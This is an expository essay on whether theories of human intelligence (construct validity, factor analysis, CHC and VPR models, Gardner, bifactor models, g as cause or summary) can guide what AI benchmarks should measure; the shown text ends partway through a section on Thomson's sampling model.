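# Can theories of intelligence tell us what AI evaluations should measure?

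## What an evaluation needs from a theory of intelligence

AI evaluation means testing AI systems to find out what they can do and how well. Evaluators usually use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare systems. Many benchmarks are named after mental abilities, such as reasoning, memory or planning, that psychologists have spent more than a century trying to define and test in people. Some evaluators therefore take their list of abilities from psychology. Others think that AI needs its own definition of intelligence, or that evaluators should stop using the concept and test systems directly on useful and dangerous tasks. Psychologists still disagree about which abilities exist, how they fit together, and whether "general intelligence" is a real cause of performance or only a summary of test scores.

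### From a score to a claim

Suppose a language model correctly answers 90% of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. That score describes the model's performance on those problems under that scoring rule. Saying that the model reasons well is a different kind of claim, because reasoning is a construct, an attribute that nobody observes directly and that testers try to measure through performance.

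*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) splits the inference from a test score to a claim into four parts: the phenomenon (for GSM8K, multi-step mathematical reasoning), the task (short answers to word problems), the metric (whether the answer exactly matches the key) and the claim researchers make about the phenomenon. The inference can fail even when the test is written and marked correctly. AIME, an American school mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on such questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

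Benchmark authors often leave this step unexamined. In the same review, 29 experts read 445 papers, published between 2018 and 2024, that introduced benchmarks for language models. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Still, there would have to be many coding errors for the share of papers with evidence that their benchmark worked as intended to be nearly all rather than about half.

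Kearns (2025) writes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users want to know whether a system can do mathematics well enough to file taxes or price insurance, and that no particular benchmark matters to them for its own sake. Kearns suggests that many flawed mathematics benchmarks together should give a better estimate than one, by the law of large numbers. Averaging reduces errors that are independent, but it does not reduce an error that all the benchmarks share. If the questions of every benchmark have leaked into the training data, the average score is also inflated. To notice this, evaluators need an idea of mathematical ability that does not come from the scores.

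### Testing tasks and testing abilities

Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, separates two kinds of evaluation that the word "benchmark" tends to blur. Task-oriented evaluation asks how well a system performs a specified set of problems. Write $M$ for the set, $\pi$ for the system, and $R(\pi,\mu)$ for its result on a problem $\mu$. The usual score is a weighted average of expected results,

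$$\Phi(\pi, M, p) = \sum_{\mu \in M} p(\mu)\, \mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)],$$

where the weight $p(\mu)$ is the probability of meeting each problem. No ability appears in the formula, and for many purposes none needs to. If $M$ is the job that the system will actually do, say reading one type of medical scan, and $p$ matches how often each case turns up, then the score is already the thing the buyer wants to know. Hernández-Orallo thinks that this is the right evaluation for specialised applications in engineering and medicine.

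Nobody can write down $M$ in advance for a system with no single job, such as an assistant or a household robot, because it will meet tasks that its designers never listed. Ability-oriented evaluation is meant for such systems. Hernández-Orallo defines a cognitive ability as a property of a person or machine that makes good performance possible across a variety of information-processing tasks. The ability is necessary for those tasks but not sufficient. For example, driving takes spatial ability, but many people with good spatial ability cannot drive. On this view, abilities are constructs that evaluators measure by using tasks as instruments.

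A system can score highly on many tasks without having a general ability. For example, a developer could build a program that detects whether the game is chess or bridge and then runs a specialised engine for that game, which Hernández-Orallo calls the "big-switch approach". Its average score over the two games would be excellent, but a buyer could not use that average to predict how it would do at a third game. General-purpose language models are not big switches in this crude sense, but the same worry applies to any model trained on material resembling the benchmark.

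In task-oriented evaluation the job determines $M$ and $p$, but when the target is an ability, somebody has to decide which abilities there are and which tasks call on them. A theory of intelligence might settle those questions. Hernández-Orallo mentioned CHC theory, a hierarchy of human abilities, as one candidate, but warned that proposals for ability-oriented evaluation were not yet well consolidated and might even be going in the wrong direction.

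### Two accounts of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a test score as a measure of the intended construct. The term comes from psychological testing in the 1950s, and its classic statement is *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). The paper starts with cases where no outside measure is good enough to check a test against. An employer can check a test meant to predict sales against actual sales, but a psychologist who wants to measure anxiety has only indicators that are themselves open to doubt.

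Their example is an imaginary test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. Using X only to predict sweating doesn't require knowing what X measures. But if somebody claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations have to be considered. X might measure academic ambition, for example, if ambitious students sweat when they fail. The psychologist therefore checks what else X correlates with, and finds correlations of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and almost none with social class or vocational aim. These results fit the anxiety explanation and count against ambition.

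Cronbach and Meehl generalise this into an account of what constructs are. They argue that saying scientifically what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They call the system of laws a nomological network. Some of its laws link constructs to each other, and some must link constructs to things that people can observe. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, so the meaning changes as the network grows. They imagine a psychologist who builds an intelligence test from seven subtests and finds that only the four verbal ones, such as vocabulary and general information, correlate with each other. The psychologist concludes that intelligence is the manipulation of words. Then a block-design puzzle, with instructions given in mime, turns out to correlate with the same four, and the psychologist has to revise the conclusion.

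Cronbach and Meehl conclude that public validation is impossible unless the users of a construct accept substantially the same network. If one researcher uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces one that a test works will convince the other that it does not. This is a problem for AI evaluation, because the meaning of "reasoning" in AI research is at least as unsettled as that of "aggressiveness".

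Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject the network account and propose a shorter definition. On their definition, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. Validity is then a fact about the world that does not depend on what researchers currently believe. Correlations between the attribute and other attributes are no longer the main evidence for validity, and Borsboom and colleagues want research on how the attribute produces the scores.

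Shoe size illustrates the appeal of the causal account. Among children, it correlates with reading scores, vocabulary and school grade because all of them rise with age. A psychologist with only those correlations might mistake shoe size for a measure of reading ability. Defenders of the network can answer that a proper network includes more laws, and that the correlation shrinks when the psychologist compares children of the same age. This seems correct, so the two accounts differ little when the network is rich. Psychology, however, lacks rich networks. Borsboom (2003), in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, remarks that what psychologists call a nomological network is usually "nomological sketchwork", too vague to determine what "general intelligence" means. Cronbach and Meehl had conceded much the same about the psychology of their day, although they thought a sketchy network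 was better than none.

The causal account has the opposite weakness, in that it demands a great deal. For most psychological attributes, nobody has traced how the attribute produces answers on a test, so the account, taken strictly, leaves the validity of most ability tests an open question. AI systems might be easier to study this way, though researchers would first need to know what to look for in the model. They can alter the inside of a model and see how its scores change, which they can rarely do with a person.

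Newton and Shaw (2015), in *Disagreement over the best way to use the word ‘validity’*, found no widespread consensus among testing specialists on what the word means. AI researchers who use the term have mostly adopted a definition based on evidence. Bean and colleagues, for example, define construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon being measured. A benchmark can meet this standard even if we don't know whether the phenomenon exists as a single thing inside the model.

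### One factor behind three tests

When people take a varied set of cognitive tests, those who do well on one tend to do well on the others. This pattern, in which all the correlations are positive, is called the positive manifold. Much of the evidence in this area comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that explains the correlations among many test scores by a few latent variables, called factors. Nobody observes these variables directly, so the analyst infers them from the scores. A test's loading on a factor, usually a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the two are related.

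Imagine three tests with these correlations across a large group of people:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Block design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Block design | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

The one-factor model treats each standardised score as the sum of a part due to the factor and a remainder, $X_i = \lambda_i F + e_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the loading. The standard assumptions, listed in Kenny's *Single Latent Variable Model* (2011), are that the remainders are unrelated to the factor and to each other. The factor is then the only thing any two tests have in common, so the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for block design reproduce the table exactly, since 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

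An analyst who has only the correlations can work backwards. Multiply the two correlations that involve vocabulary and divide by the one that does not. The loadings for arithmetic and block design cancel, which leaves the vocabulary loading squared:

$$\lambda_1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.48}{0.42}} = \sqrt{0.64} = 0.8.$$

So the factor accounts for 64% of the variance in vocabulary scores, and the other 36% is specific to the test or plain error. (Strictly, −0.8 would do as well, if the other two loadings were also negative. The analyst picks the sign by deciding whether the factor stands for ability or for inability.)

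The perfect fit is weak evidence for the model, because three loadings can be chosen to match almost any three positive correlations. There are exceptions. Correlations of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 would require a squared loading of 1.87, and no test can share 187% of its variance with anything. A fourth test makes the model easier to refute, because four loadings must now reproduce six correlations. A maze test with a loading of 0.5, for example, would have to correlate 0.40 with vocabulary, 0.35 with arithmetic and 0.30 with block design. If its correlation with block design were 0.50 instead, perhaps because both tests involve shapes, no single factor could reproduce all six correlations, and the analyst would have to add something to the model, such as a narrower spatial ability.

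Even if a model passes this test, it doesn't show what the factor is, because rival theories can explain the same correlations without a common cause. Cronbach and Meehl allow an analyst to treat factors as a convenient frame of reference, but they put a heavy burden of proof on anyone who calls them real dimensions. Borsboom and colleagues would not count the three tests as valid measures of a general ability until someone had shown that the factor is real.

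The loadings also depend on the group as much as on the tests. If people in a second group differed only half as much on the factor (a quarter of the variance) and everything else stayed the same, the correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic would fall from 0.56 to about 0.24, although neither test had changed and each depended on the factor exactly as before. These correlations describe differences between test-takers, so a single test-taker, human or machine, has none.

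### Five requirements

A theory of intelligence has to supply five things before it can specify what an evaluation should measure. These requirements follow from the points above and are the standard for judging the theories and evaluation programmes below.

1. A list of constructs, with definitions clear enough that two evaluators would agree on what falls outside each one. "Mathematical reasoning" is so far only a label. It becomes a construct when the theory also rules something out, such as repeating a memorised solution.

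2. The relations among the constructs. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 61.2% treated their phenomenon as a composite of several abilities, and a composite needs a rule for combining its parts. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, makes a related point about scales: numbers for capability are meaningful only if the relation "at least as capable as" has the right properties among the systems themselves. If one model is better at proofs and another at recall, there is no fact about which is more capable overall until a theory says how proofs and recall bear on each other.

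3. A rule that links each construct to tasks. It should tell an evaluator which tasks call on the ability, how to sample from them, and what else they call on. GSM8K problems also take reading, and a model can fail one by misreading it. Without such a rule an evaluator cannot tell a failure of reasoning from a failure to follow the answer format.

4. The population for which all this holds. Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as an attribute "of people", and nearly all the evidence on human abilities comes from correlations across people. A set of language models is a different population, which varies in different ways. Kearns argues that model size predicts benchmark scores so strongly that a factor extracted from many models can end up as a stand-in for size, a variable with no obvious human counterpart.

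5. Predictions that could fail. The three-test example fitted one factor almost automatically, and so gave hardly any support to the idea of a general ability. For Cronbach and Meehl, someone who claims that a test reflects a construct cannot keep the claim in the face of recurrent negative results. If GSM8K measures mathematical reasoning, then changing the names in a problem should leave a model's score about where it was. Kearns cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which changes of this kind, seemingly meaningless, shifted benchmark performance drastically.

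## How theorists divide human cognitive abilities

*Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) notes that when Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman surveyed two dozen experts on intelligence in 1986, they got two dozen definitions. Psychologists who study the structure of abilities mostly start from test scores rather than a definition. They give many tests to many people and use the correlations between scores to group the tests. They largely agree that the correlations are positive, but agree much less about how to group the tests.

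### From one factor to a hierarchy

Charles Spearman proposed the first theory of how cognitive abilities are divided in 1904. In his theory, a general factor, g, contributes to performance on every cognitive test, and each test also draws on a specific factor that no other test shares. This is the one-factor model from the vocabulary, arithmetic and block-design example, applied to all tests. The model fails when some tests have more in common than g, as block design and mazes might. Psychologists call the extra factor that such tests share a group factor.

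In 1938, Louis Thurstone proposed a model made up only of group factors. These were seven to nine "primary mental abilities", such as numerical facility, spatial relations and perceptual speed, which he took to be independent of each other (Major, 2013, *Cognitive abilities, personality and interests*). Spearman and his colleagues objected that these abilities were correlated, so the same data could yield a general factor alongside smaller group factors. By 1947, Thurstone had accepted that his data contained higher-order factors, which explain the correlations among other factors.

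Both camps could claim the same data because a table of correlations does not determine a unique set of factors. Suppose two verbal tests correlate 0.60 with each other, two spatial tests do the same, and each verbal test correlates 0.30 with each spatial test. One analyst posits a verbal and a spatial factor that correlate 0.50, with every test loading 0.77 on its own factor. This gives correlations of 0.77² ≈ 0.60 within each pair and half that across pairs. Another analyst posits a general factor and two uncorrelated group factors, one verbal and one spatial, with every test loading 0.55 on the general factor and 0.55 on its own group factor. The general factor then contributes 0.55² ≈ 0.30 to every correlation, and the group factor adds another 0.30 within each pair. Both models reproduce every correlation, so more data of this kind could not decide between them.

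Raymond Cattell instead divided abilities into fluid ability (Gf), which people use on unfamiliar problems where prior knowledge helps little, and crystallised ability (Gc), the knowledge they have acquired and can apply. He and his student John Horn extended the list to eight broad abilities, including visual processing, processing speed and quantitative knowledge. Horn rejected a general ability (g), partly because the broad abilities age differently. Fluid scores fall during adulthood while vocabulary holds up or improves, which is hard to explain if one general ability underlies both. Major objects that nearly every study that could have found a general factor found one, and that fluid and crystallised factors correlate as highly as 0.85.

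John Carroll's 1993 survey is the largest piece of evidence for a hierarchy. He reanalysed 461 datasets and arranged the factors he found in three strata, with narrow abilities at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and g at the top. Kevin McGrew later merged this scheme with Cattell and Horn's extended list to form CHC theory. The version Major describes has ten broad abilities and six more that are "tentatively identified". Each broad ability covers several narrow ones. Processing speed, for example, includes how fast people compare visual symbols. McGrew called Carroll's synthesis a "Rosetta stone" for the field, although Carroll questioned whether the merger was needed.

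Carroll's 461 datasets are weaker evidence for the middle layer than their number suggests. According to Major, all but two of them contained three or fewer broad factors, so hardly any could show how ten broad abilities fit together. Carroll also relied on exploratory factor analysis, in which the analyst derives the factors from the correlations. In confirmatory analysis, the analyst states a structure in advance and measures how well it fits, which makes it possible to compare rival structures on the same data. Later confirmatory studies have supported the broad abilities of CHC, but many of them used test batteries designed with CHC or its predecessors in mind and did not test a rival structure.

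### The verbal, perceptual and image-rotation map

In *The structure of human intelligence*, Johnson and Bouchard (2005) compared three models by fitting them to the scores of 436 adults on 42 tests. They tested the fluid-crystallised model, Carroll's three strata, and an older British model by Philip Vernon that had g at the top and only two broad groups below it. Vernon's verbal group covered verbal, scholastic and numerical ability, and his perceptual group covered spatial ability, mechanical knowledge, and perceptual and motor skills. Vernon's model fitted best, and it fitted better still when Johnson and Bouchard added a third group for mentally rotating images. They called the result the verbal, perceptual and image-rotation model, or VPR.

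Major repeated the comparison with data from Project TALENT, which tested about 376,000 American high-school students in 1960. The test designers followed none of the rival theories, so the battery was not built to favor any of them. VPR again fitted best, this time against CHC and Horn's extended list. In the published version, Major, Johnson and Deary (2012) ran the models on a set of 37 tests, many of them tests of specific knowledge, and on a narrower set of 22 that left out most of the knowledge tests.

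CHC and VPR group tests differently. CHC separates reasoning from knowledge, so it puts a quiz about engines with other knowledge tests and a paper-folding puzzle with visual processing. VPR sorts tests by their content and puts these two together, because people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. Johnson and Gottesman (2006), in *Clarifying process versus structure in human intelligence*, conclude that the fluid-crystallised distinction contributes little to understanding how abilities are structured.

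One weakness in the support for VPR is that Wendy Johnson co-wrote the 2005 study, co-wrote the critique with Gottesman and supervised Major's thesis. The result would be more convincing if a group with no stake in it had found it several times. Kyllonen, writing for the OECD, doubts that VPR and CHC disagree deeply. He describes VPR as having a general factor, three major factors below it, about nine factors below those and then many narrow ones, and he sees the difference from CHC as one of emphasis rather than kind. This is a fair description of the structure, but it is less helpful to someone deciding which layer to report, because a report with three scores differs from one with ten even if one diagram could contain both.

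### Gardner, Sternberg and the abilities that tests leave out

Howard Gardner and Robert Sternberg both argue that factor analysts study too narrow a range of abilities. Gardner's 1983 theory, in its later form, has eight intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic, naturalistic, interpersonal and intrapersonal. He argues that societies depend on all of these to solve problems and make things, while schools and their tests mostly reward linguistic and logical ability. He drew on evidence that factor analysts rarely use, such as prodigies and patients whose brain damage had destroyed one ability and spared others. If the intelligences are largely independent, scores on tests of them should correlate weakly.

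*Beyond g* (Visser, Ashton and Vernon, 2006) tested this on 200 people. Each person took two tests for each of Gardner's eight domains and a separate test of general ability. Every test of a purely cognitive ability correlated with general ability, and a large general factor (g) emerged. The two tests with the highest loadings on g were a classification task from the naturalistic domain and a test of mathematical reasoning. The musical tests, the bodily-kinesthetic tests and one of the intrapersonal tests did not correlate with general ability. RIOT IQ (2026), a company that sells intelligence tests, reports that in most domains the two tests meant to measure the same intelligence had little in common once g was removed, which may be worse for the theory.

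In a passage reproduced in RIOT IQ's *Are there multiple intelligences in the human mind*, Gardner grants that almost every test of ability correlates at least a little with the others, but he argues that the correlations partly reflect standard test formats, which favour linguistic and analytical skill. Visser had tried to address this by including nonverbal measures in most domains, and the general factor still appeared. A defender can still say that no short test captures what a dancer or a therapist does. But Gardner resisted developing a standardised test of his own, and without one it is hard to say what result would count against him. The musical and bodily results do support part of his claim, since g evidently does not cover everything that people value as a skill. Factor analysis can't settle whether those skills should be called intelligences or talents, because that is a question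 about words.

Sternberg distinguishes analytical, creative and practical intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to learn from experience and adapt to one's surroundings, and stresses that different cultures call for different adaptations. On this view, a school arithmetic test would understate the ability of a street trader who fails it but calculates quickly at the stall. Unlike Gardner, Sternberg built a test with a separate score for each of his three intelligences. Nathan Brody reanalysed Sternberg's data in 2003 and argued that the three scores correlated with each other and with established tests of general ability, so much of what they predicted could be due to g. Sternberg does not deny that academic tests share a general factor, but he has long maintained that it looks general because the usual batteries sample a narrow range of academic tasks.

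That sampling argument applies to every map in this section. A factor can appear only if the battery contains several tests that draw on it, so an ability that nobody tested will be missing however many people take the battery. Major counts this dependence on the battery, along with dependence on the people tested, as a known disadvantage of hierarchical models.

### Two ways to connect g to the tests

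Theorists who accept both g and broad abilities still have to say how the two are connected. For a vocabulary test, the two usual answers look like this:

- Higher-order model: g → verbal ability → vocabulary score
- Bifactor model: g → vocabulary score ← verbal ability

In the higher-order model, g affects the vocabulary score only through verbal ability. In the bifactor model, g affects the score directly, and "verbal ability" means what the verbal tests still have in common after accounting for g. So a person with high g and no special gift for language would have high verbal ability in the first model but average verbal ability in the second.

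The four-test example fits both. If verbal ability loads 0.71 on g and each verbal test loads 0.77 on verbal ability, each test's indirect loading on g is 0.71 × 0.77 = 0.55, which is the direct loading in the bifactor version. The models come apart when a factor has more tests with unequal loadings. Write $d$ for the loading of verbal ability on g and $c_i$ for the loading of test $i$ on verbal ability. In the higher-order model the test's loading on g is $c_i d$, and its loading on the part of verbal ability that is independent of g is $c_i\sqrt{1-d^2}$. Their ratio,

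$$\frac{c_i d}{c_i\sqrt{1-d^2}} = \frac{d}{\sqrt{1-d^2}},$$

does not depend on the test. With $d = 0.8$, every verbal test must depend on g and on purely verbal ability in the proportion 4 to 3. Vocabulary might have loadings of 0.72 and 0.54 and spelling 0.40 and 0.30, but spelling could not have 0.30 and 0.40. The bifactor model has no such constraint.

*The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* (Cucina and Byle, 2017) compared the two models 166 times, using 58 datasets from 31 test batteries with a total of 1.7 million test-takers. The bifactor model fitted significantly better in 164 of the comparisons. Its median score was 0.92 on a common index of fit where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 for the higher-order model.

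A better fit for the bifactor model is not decisive, because the higher-order model is a special case of it, so the bifactor model has more freedom to match any set of correlations, including accidental ones. Cucina and Byle report simulations by Grant Morgan and colleagues, who generated artificial data from a higher-order structure and then fitted both models. The usual fit statistics wrongly favored the bifactor model 64% to 83% of the time, depending on the statistic and the sample size. Aja Murray and Wendy Johnson found in another simulation that small complications in the data, such as a test that draws on two broad abilities, can also shift the comparison towards the bifactor model. Gilles Gignac answered that those complications matter because they violate the constant ratio that the higher-order model requires, and that anyone who prefers that model should explain why the ratio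 ought to be constant.

Cucina and Byle reply that their bifactor model won far more often than the simulated bias would produce. But their 166 comparisons are not independent, since many reuse the same data with a different technical fix, and Morgan's simulations left out the complications that worried Murray and Johnson. A stricter method first searches for groups of tests that each measure a single factor cleanly, and compares the models only on those. Of 50 analyses, 34 produced no such group, which counts against a simple higher-order structure. Only two datasets allowed the comparison. The higher-order model did better on every statistic in one, and the result was split in the other. The bifactor model is probably the better description of most batteries, but its margin of victory is weak evidence of how abilities are organised in people.

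### Whether the broad abilities can be measured separately

In 2019 Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom combined such doubts into a general case against CHC. They noted that independent reanalyses of commercial test batteries tend to find fewer factors than the publishers report, and that the broad abilities have little reliable variance left once g is removed. A well-known case is the fifth edition of the Wechsler scale for children. Its publisher reports five broad scores, but Canivez and colleagues found four factors when they reanalysed the sixteen subtests, because the visual-spatial and fluid-reasoning tests formed a single factor.

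Carroll's own work contains similar results. According to Major, Carroll reanalysed three datasets from Project TALENT. In ninth-grade boys, he found seven narrow factors that belong under four broad abilities in his theory, but he obtained only one broad factor. In girls, he obtained three broad factors. In the third dataset, he found five narrow factors that belong under three broad abilities, but again obtained only one broad factor.

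The point about variance can be checked with simple arithmetic. Broad abilities correlate with each other at roughly 0.6 on average, so about 60% of the variance in a typical one is shared with the rest and 40% is its own. Suppose that a battery measures such an ability with two subtests, each loading 0.7 on it. About 39% of the variance in the combined score then reflects g, 26% reflects the ability itself, and the remaining third is specific to the subtests or error. A psychologist who tells parents that their child is weak in visual processing is relying mostly on the other three quarters. (Cucina and Byle state that g outweighs the unique part of a broad ability once the ability's loading on g exceeds 0.50. By the usual formula the threshold is 0.71, where the squared loading reaches one half, but many broad abilities pass that as well.)

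CHC's defenders reply that a commercial battery is poorly suited to detecting ten abilities. A child has to be able to complete it in an hour or two, so it often has only two subtests per ability, and a bifactor model needs at least three per factor. Combining several batteries provides more subtests per ability. The main example is a 2020 study by Jacqueline Caemmerer and colleagues, which *More than “just 1 g”?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026) describes as impressively large. It specified six broad abilities across batteries, including fluid and crystallised ability. The defenders can also cite the simulations above, since some of the evidence against the broad abilities comes from bifactor models.

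This reply is a better defense of the existence of the broad abilities than of interpreting a single person's profile of scores, where Canivez and Youngstrom's critique is strongest. With ten subtests instead of two, the arithmetic above gives 54% for g, 36% for the ability itself and 9% for everything else. The error nearly disappears, but the ability's own share cannot rise above 40% however many subtests are added, because the overlap with g is a property of the people, not of the test. Evaluators of AI systems can run far more tasks than a child can sit through, so they can fix the problem of short tests, but they still have to measure how much the abilities overlap with g in AI systems.

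### Fluid or crystallised ability as the core of g

Sarraf and colleagues describe a puzzle about which ability is closest to g. Among the broad abilities, it appears to be fluid ability. In Caemmerer's study, fluid ability had the strongest loading on g, and nothing statistically significant remained of it after g was removed. Among single tests, however, vocabulary and general knowledge tests tend to have higher g loadings than puzzles with abstract figures. Kees-Jan Kan and colleagues found that this remains true after correcting for each test's reliability.

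The two findings are compatible. In a higher-order model, a test's loading on g is its loading on a broad ability multiplied by that ability's loading on g. If a figure puzzle loads 0.65 on fluid ability and fluid ability loads 1.0 on g, the puzzle loads 0.65 on g. If vocabulary loads 0.85 on crystallised ability and crystallised ability loads only 0.85 on g, vocabulary still has the higher loading on g, at 0.72. The remaining question is why a single vocabulary test represents crystallised ability so well while a single puzzle represents fluid ability rather badly.

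Kan's explanation uses Cattell's investment theory, in which people build up knowledge by applying their fluid ability to learning. Vocabulary would then reflect many years of using fluid ability, and g and fluid ability would be the same thing. Emilio Ferrer and John McArdle tested the theory in 2004 by tracking how the abilities change over time, and concluded that fluid ability does not seem to be invested in this way. Kan and colleagues answer that education also contributes to knowledge, which is surely true but makes the theory harder to refute. Sarraf and colleagues suggest instead that fluid ability is a cluster of processes, such as working memory and abstract reasoning, and that a single puzzle can test only part of the cluster before it becomes too hard for most people. They also make the much more speculative proposal that there are two different general factors.

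The claim that fluid ability is identical to g also depends on models that sometimes give impossible estimates, such as negative variances. Major notes that this often happens in studies that find the two indistinguishable, and Cucina and Byle found negative variances most often for fluid ability or its tests. They take this as a sign that fluid ability and g are nearly equivalent, but it could equally mean that the model is wrong. The loadings support using a vocabulary test as a single quick measure of general ability in people, but this assumes that the test-takers learned their words in roughly comparable ways.

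### Six tests under three maps

The table sorts six tests under CHC, VPR and Gardner's theory. The placements under VPR are approximate, because its narrow factors depend on which tests are in the battery.

| Test | CHC | VPR | Gardner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Crystallised ability | Verbal | Linguistic |
| Arithmetic | Quantitative knowledge | Verbal | Logical-mathematical |
| Mechanical information | Domain-specific knowledge | Perceptual | No clear place |
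| Block design | Visual processing | Perceptual | Spatial |
| Mental rotation | Visual processing | Image rotation | Spatial |
| Matching symbols against the clock | Processing speed | Perceptual | No clear place |

An evaluator who follows CHC would report five scores from these tests and would want more tests of fluid reasoning and memory. One who follows VPR would report three scores. Gardner's theory also gives three, but two of the tests don't fit any of its categories, and five of its intelligences go untested. A follower of Spearman would report one score and treat the remaining variation in results as specific to each test.

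If an AI system answers nearly every question about gears and engines but fails most block-design puzzles, an evaluator using CHC would report a strength in knowledge and a weakness in visual processing. Under VPR, both results go into the perceptual score, which comes out average and hides the difference. This would have mattered less for the students of 1960, because those who knew about machines also tended to do well on spatial tests. An AI system that learned about engines from text may not show the same link.

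## Whether general intelligence is a cause or a statistical summary

Psychologists use the letter g for two different things. One is the general factor that an analyst extracts from a table of correlations, and hardly anyone disputes that it exists. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) points out that when all the correlations in a table are positive, a pattern called the positive manifold, it follows mathematically that an analyst can extract a factor on which every test loads positively. One factor may still not account for all the correlations, as with block design and mazes in the four-test example. The other g is a proposed cause, something in people that makes them do better or worse on all the tests, and after more than a century psychologists still do not agree on what it would be.

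Kovacs and Conway explain the difference with an imaginary test-taker called John. If John has a better vocabulary than most people, he will probably also do better than most at mental rotation, since scores on the two tests are correlated. But the correlation does not show that John used his general intelligence to answer both tests, because it describes differences between people and not how any one person solves a problem.

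Not every defender of g makes the claim about John. Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known, denied that g is a mental process and thought it reflected some property affecting all mental processes, such as their speed. Deary, Cox and Ritchie, in *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook* (2016), compare a similar theory to a cassette player. The tapes, which vary in quality, are a person's specific abilities, and a poor player makes them all sound worse. This form of the causal view requires only that people differ in some general property of the brain, and that this causes part of the difference in their scores on every test.

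### The evidence for a common cause

In 2004 Wendy Johnson and colleagues found that the general factors from different test batteries, taken by the same people, correlated almost perfectly. So g depends little on which tests a battery includes, at least when each battery covers a wide range of abilities. Many psychologists find it natural to conclude that all the batteries measure one real thing.

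More recent support comes from genetics. *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits* (de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues, 2021) analysed seven short tests from UK Biobank, a large British health study, each taken by between 11,263 and 331,679 people. It used common single-letter differences in DNA to estimate genetic correlations, which measure how far the variants associated with better scores on one test are also associated with better scores on another. All the genetic correlations were positive, and they averaged 0.53, compared with 0.23 for the correlations between the test scores themselves. A single genetic factor accounted for an average of 58% of the genetic variance in the tests. The share was 95% for a test in which people alternate between numbers and letters in order, but only 9% for reaction time.

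De la Fuente and colleagues also found 30 places in the genome associated with the general genetic factor. At 24 places, including three of those 30, the associations with the seven tests did not fit the pattern expected of a variant that acts through g. The researchers suspect that those three have little to do with g. One of the 24 places contains a variant in APOE, a gene that affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease. The variant's associations with most of the tests tracked how strongly each test reflected g, but it had almost no association with verbal and numerical reasoning, a test on which older participants did about as well as younger ones.

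These results make it hard to dismiss the positive manifold as a product of test formats or schooling alone. But a genetic factor is still something an analyst extracts from positive correlations. Suppose one variant affects a process used in three of the tests, and another affects a process used in four. The genetic correlations could all be positive even though no variant affects every test. Or suppose a variant directly affects only memory, and a good memory helps a child learn words and solve problems. The variant would then be associated with all three abilities. De la Fuente and colleagues discuss both possibilities and conclude that their discoveries alone cannot determine the cause of the positive manifold. They also had only one test for most abilities, and all their participants were of European ancestry and lived in the United Kingdom.

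Deary and colleagues report that the condition of the brain's white matter, which connects its regions, accounts for about 10% of the variance in g, and that adding other brain measures raised this to 20% in older people. Some of these measures do not correlate with each other, which suggests that g has several biological causes.

Kovacs and Conway think brain damage provides the best evidence against a general ability. Some patients lose spatial ability and keep their verbal ability, while others show the reverse. If John used the same ability for vocabulary and mental rotation, an injury could not take away only one of them. This is a good argument against g as an ability that people use, but a much weaker one against the cassette-player version, because ruining one tape doesn't change the player.

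They also cite the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores from one generation to the next. Scores on reasoning tests with abstract figures rose by as much as 15 points per generation, but vocabulary and mental arithmetic gained only two or three points in half a century. An increase in g alone would have raised all of these scores. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (2024) compared Austrian groups tested in 2005, 2011 and 2018, and found that scores had risen while the positive correlations among them had weakened. Neither result refutes a common cause. Specific abilities can improve while g stays the same, and weaker correlations may only mean that people differ less on g.

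### Thomson's sampling model

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear in test scores even when no general ability produced them. He supposed that the mind contains very many small, independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random sample of them. Any two tests will then share some bonds by chance, and the shared bonds make their scores correlate.

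Suppose there are 100 bonds, that people differ on each one independently and by the same amount, and that a test score is the sum of the bonds the test uses. A vocabulary test uses 64 of them and an arithmetic test uses 49. By chance, about 31 of the arithmetic bonds will also be vocabulary bonds (64% of 49 is 31.36). The variance of each score is proportional to the number of bonds used, and the covariance to the number shared, so the correlation is 31.36/√(64 × 49) = 0.56. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the fractions of all $N$ bonds that two tests use, then

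$$r_{12} = \frac{p_1p_2N}{\sqrt{p_1N \times p_2N}} = \sqrt{p_1p_2}.$$

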